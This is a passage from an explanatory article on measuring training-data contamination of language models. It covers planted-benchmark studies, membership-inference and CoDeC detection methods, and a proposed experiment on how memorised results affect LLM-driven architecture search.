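When a model's training data are secret, Zhou and colleagues suggest searching the largest open corpus instead. If the winning cells are common there, they are probably in the secret data too, but the secret data may contain them even if the open corpus does not.

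### Planting a benchmark on purpose

Researchers who plant test problems in the training data choose which problems go in and how many times, so they can measure what would have happened without the leak, which a corpus search can't show. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* trained small models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. MATH's test set has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions.

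Up to ten copies made little difference to the scores. The scores rose sharply at about 100 copies and reached the maximum at the highest numbers of copies. For the largest model, 100 copies make up about 2% of the training tokens, far more than an accidental leak would be likely to add.

Even one copy lowered the models' loss on the solutions, meaning they gave the correct text a higher probability. For almost all the models, the loss fell below the lowest value that the researchers estimated unlimited training on clean data could reach. That estimate is extrapolated from five small models, so it may be wrong. Still, a model can show signs of having seen a text after far fewer copies than it needs to write the text out.

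The researchers also used these models to check whether altering known problems exposes memorisation. They reworded the problems in one version and changed the numbers in another. The largest models solved at most two in 5,000 (0.04%) of the altered problems, however many copies of the originals they had seen. The alterations therefore exposed the memorisation completely. But the clean model also scored almost zero, so these models had too little mathematical ability to show any partial benefit from memorisation. A larger model might apply a memorised method to the new numbers.

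### Short cells and long programs

How well a model recites a memorised solution depends on the solution's length and on the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less likely token. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token. With 1,000 copies in the training data, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the score by a factor of up to 40, to the level of a clean model. With 316 copies, the same change cut the largest model's accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

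Each token is another chance to leave the memorised text. If a model has a 99% chance of continuing correctly at each step, it completes 30 tokens 74% of the time and 1,000 tokens 0.004% of the time. The real pattern is less severe because a model often becomes surer as it goes along. The researchers describe the average loss at token *t* as

loss(*t*) ≈ *E* + *A* × *t*<sup>−α</sup>

where *E* is the uncertainty that never goes away, *A* sets the size of the rest, and α is how fast that part fades. If *E* is close to zero and α is above 1, the chance of finishing the solution levels off instead of falling towards zero, however long the solution is. Raising the temperature has roughly the effect of dividing α by the temperature, so a solution that is stable at a low temperature can fall apart at a higher one.

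Applying this to design search is an inference, since the experiment used only mathematics solutions. A cell from NAS-Bench-201 has six operations, so a model that has memorised it could probably reproduce it even at a high temperature. A program that defines a whole network may run to thousands of tokens, so a model is much less likely to reproduce it word for word under the same conditions, though it could still reproduce the design in different code.

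Repeating a blind guess at several temperatures would therefore be more useful for programs than for cells. Writing out a published program at temperature 0 but never at temperature 1 suggests that the model has a fragile, word-for-word memory of it. A short cell that the model produces at both temperatures could come from memory or from settled expertise. Short answers are also harder to recall, because the formula puts the greatest uncertainty at the start of a text, and a prompt that doesn't resemble the source may never get the model to begin the right string.

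### Random planting in larger models

In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with one or eight billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. They planted book passages, biographies and test questions in the training data, and randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Random assignment removes the problem with the APPS comparison, because the planted questions are no easier on average than the ones left out. The planted text made up only 0.08% of the 100-billion-token corpus.

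A single copy raised accuracy on three of the test sets in the Hubble models trained on 100 billion tokens. That seems to conflict with the MATH study, in which ten copies had little effect. The most likely reason is that a model only has to choose between a few short answers in most of the Hubble tests, but has to write out a solution to a MATH problem. Hubble's models are also much larger, and larger models memorise from fewer copies. A search in which an LLM ranks ten given cells may therefore be easier to contaminate than one in which it writes a program.

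The same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus. Timing also mattered. The final model had forgotten text that the researchers planted only in the first quarter of training, but it memorised text planted only in the last quarter more than text spread throughout. Material added late in a model's development is therefore a particular concern, including any benchmark problems that developers use in post-training.

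The models could not always use what they had memorised when a question's form changed. Wei and colleagues planted questions from WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, in either a multiple-choice or a fill-in format. When the models were tested in the other format, they scored lower on the planted questions than on unseen ones. Models trained on paraphrases of questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also failed to answer the originals.

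With biographies, however, models trained on several paraphrases of a person's biography could answer new queries about that person. When there were many copies, the larger model did this better after training on paraphrases than on exact duplicates, at least when the query gave only the person's name.

A well-known NAS result is probably more like the biographies, because papers describe the same winning cell in tables, code and prose. A model may therefore learn it in a form it can use in an unfamiliar prompt. An HPOBench score that exists in a single data file is more like an exact duplicate, and a model may be unable to use it outside its original format. Neither planting study tested designs, so these comparisons are also inferences.

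### Reading the probabilities

If a single copy of a text lowers a model's loss on it, researchers might be able to detect contamination without having the model reproduce the text. Membership inference uses the probabilities a model assigns to a text to decide whether the text was in its training data. The simplest version uses the average loss. Another, called Min-K%, uses only the least likely tokens, on the theory that a text the model was trained on should contain fewer tokens that it gives a very low probability.

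A common measure of a test's success is the AUC, the chance that the test scores a randomly chosen seen text as more familiar than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 50%. The Hubble models show directly how AUC depends on the number of copies of a text in the training data. These figures are for MMLU questions in the larger model, trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies in training data | Average loss | Min-K%++, a refined version of Min-K% |
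|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 58% |
| 4 | 63% | 73% |
| 16 | 86% | 94% |
| 64 | 100% | 99% |
| 256 | 100% | 99% |

So the methods work on text that appeared dozens of times in a model's training data, but perform close to chance on text that appeared once. Fu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after reviewing 50 papers on detecting contamination. They tested three of the assumptions behind the methods, including that a model assigns higher probability to text it was trained on. On pretraining data, every method performed close to chance. On data from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, results varied widely, and the AUC reached 99.4% on one medical dataset.

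They also showed that a method can look better than it is when the seen and unseen texts come from different domains. The AUC could then be very high or very low, depending mainly on which domain was easier for the model to predict. A test that compared NAS-Bench-201 cells with ordinary code would have this problem, and could classify the cells as unseen just because their notation is unusual.

Zhou and colleagues tested perplexity, a measure based on average loss, on 1,300 programming problems, half of which had leaked into StarCoder's training data. Among the problems with the lowest perplexity, usually 40 to 50% had leaked, no better than picking at random. But the test was hard because the clean problems came from pairs that the automatic filter had flagged, so they resembled something in the training data even though people had judged them not to be duplicates.

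A newer method has worked much better on code. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Keep Evaluation Fair*, fine-tune a separate model on part of a benchmark to learn how a model behaves on problems it has seen. They then train a classifier on several signs, including whether the generated program passes its tests and how closely it resembles the reference solution. Its AUC, averaged over eight benchmarks, was between 0.89 and 0.95 for each of four models.

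These results don't contradict the others, because Zhao and colleagues planted the problems by fine-tuning for 20 epochs (20 passes through the data) at the very end of training. Repeated, late exposure is the easiest kind to detect. On a real leak, their method identified over 65% of the 108 APPS problems known to be in StarCoder's data. That is encouraging, but the detection rate needs to be compared with the false-alarm rate, since a method that flagged 65% of all problems at random would catch as many.

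### Does another example help?

CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, tests a whole dataset instead of a single text. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, start from the observation that an example from an unfamiliar dataset usually helps a model to predict the next item. If the model already knows the dataset, the example adds little and may disrupt what it has memorised. The test has four steps:

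1. Measure the average log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of an item.
2. Put another item from the same dataset in front of it and measure again.
3. Subtract the first figure from the second to get Δ.
4. Repeat this for every item. The contamination score is the percentage of items for which Δ is below zero.

In tests on 13 models with known training data, CoDeC separated datasets in the training data from unseen ones with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 75.7% for average loss and 78.5% for Min-K%. The researchers treat CoDeC scores above 80% as a warning of contamination. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but some reached 60%, so the researchers recommend comparing several models on the same dataset.

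The AUC may overstate the method's performance, because the unseen datasets were published after the models' training data ended. They differed from the seen datasets in date and source, as well as in whether the models had been trained on them. Fu and colleagues warn about this kind of mismatch. Zawalski and colleagues partly addressed the problem in a separate experiment, in which they fine-tuned four models on particular datasets, including ones the models had not seen, and the scores rose above 90% every time.

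But fine-tuning a model on some MMLU questions also gave high CoDeC scores on MMLU questions that were not in its training data. CoDeC therefore detects familiarity with a kind of data and can't show that a model was trained on a particular item. A model could score highly on a list of NAS-Bench-201 cells because its training data included the notation, even if they included none of the cells' accuracies.

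A score table allows a cleaner comparison that doesn't require access to undisclosed training data. Training the same network again from a different random start gives a slightly different accuracy. Researchers could retrain a few hundred cells with the original code and settings, then check whether a model gives higher probabilities to the published decimals than to the new ones. Expertise alone wouldn't be enough to distinguish the two sets of decimals, so the test would detect memory of the scores. It would not detect memory of the winning cell alone, and it would work only if researchers can obtain the model's probabilities for a supplied text.

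### From seeing an answer to using it in a search

Even a perfect membership test would not show whether contamination affected a search. StarCoder failed on most of the APPS problems it had seen, and the Hubble models failed on planted questions in a new format. Feedback during a search can also lead a model towards a remembered design or away from it.

To measure this directly, researchers would have to plant search results in a model's training data and then run the search. They could start by scoring every design in several dozen new search tasks. Tuning small random forests would be suitable because each trial takes little compute. They would then choose at random which tasks to plant, how many copies to use, and whether to plant the winning design, the score table or a paper describing the solution method. The planted text should include both exact copies and paraphrases.

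Some of the planted answers should also be false, such as a statement that a mediocre design is the best. Sound design knowledge gives no reason to prefer that design, so a model that proposes it more often than an otherwise identical model trained without the planted text is recalling the answer.

The study would need to record several outcomes for each task:

- the probability the model gives to the planted design;
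- whether it can state the design when asked by name;
- the rank of its blind guess, with and without the name;
- its regret after each trial, compared with the unplanted model;
- how soon it abandons a false answer once the scores contradict it.

Running the other contamination tests on the same tasks would then show how often each one detects a planted answer and how often it raises a false alarm. With only 20 planted tasks, a detection rate of 50% would have a standard error of 11 percentage points.

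The model must also be able to conduct a search, which rules out the small models in the MATH study. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers might continue training an existing open one on the planted text. The Hubble results suggest that this would exaggerate recall, because models best recall the text they were trained on last. Training the model on plenty of new text after the planted text would make the test more realistic.
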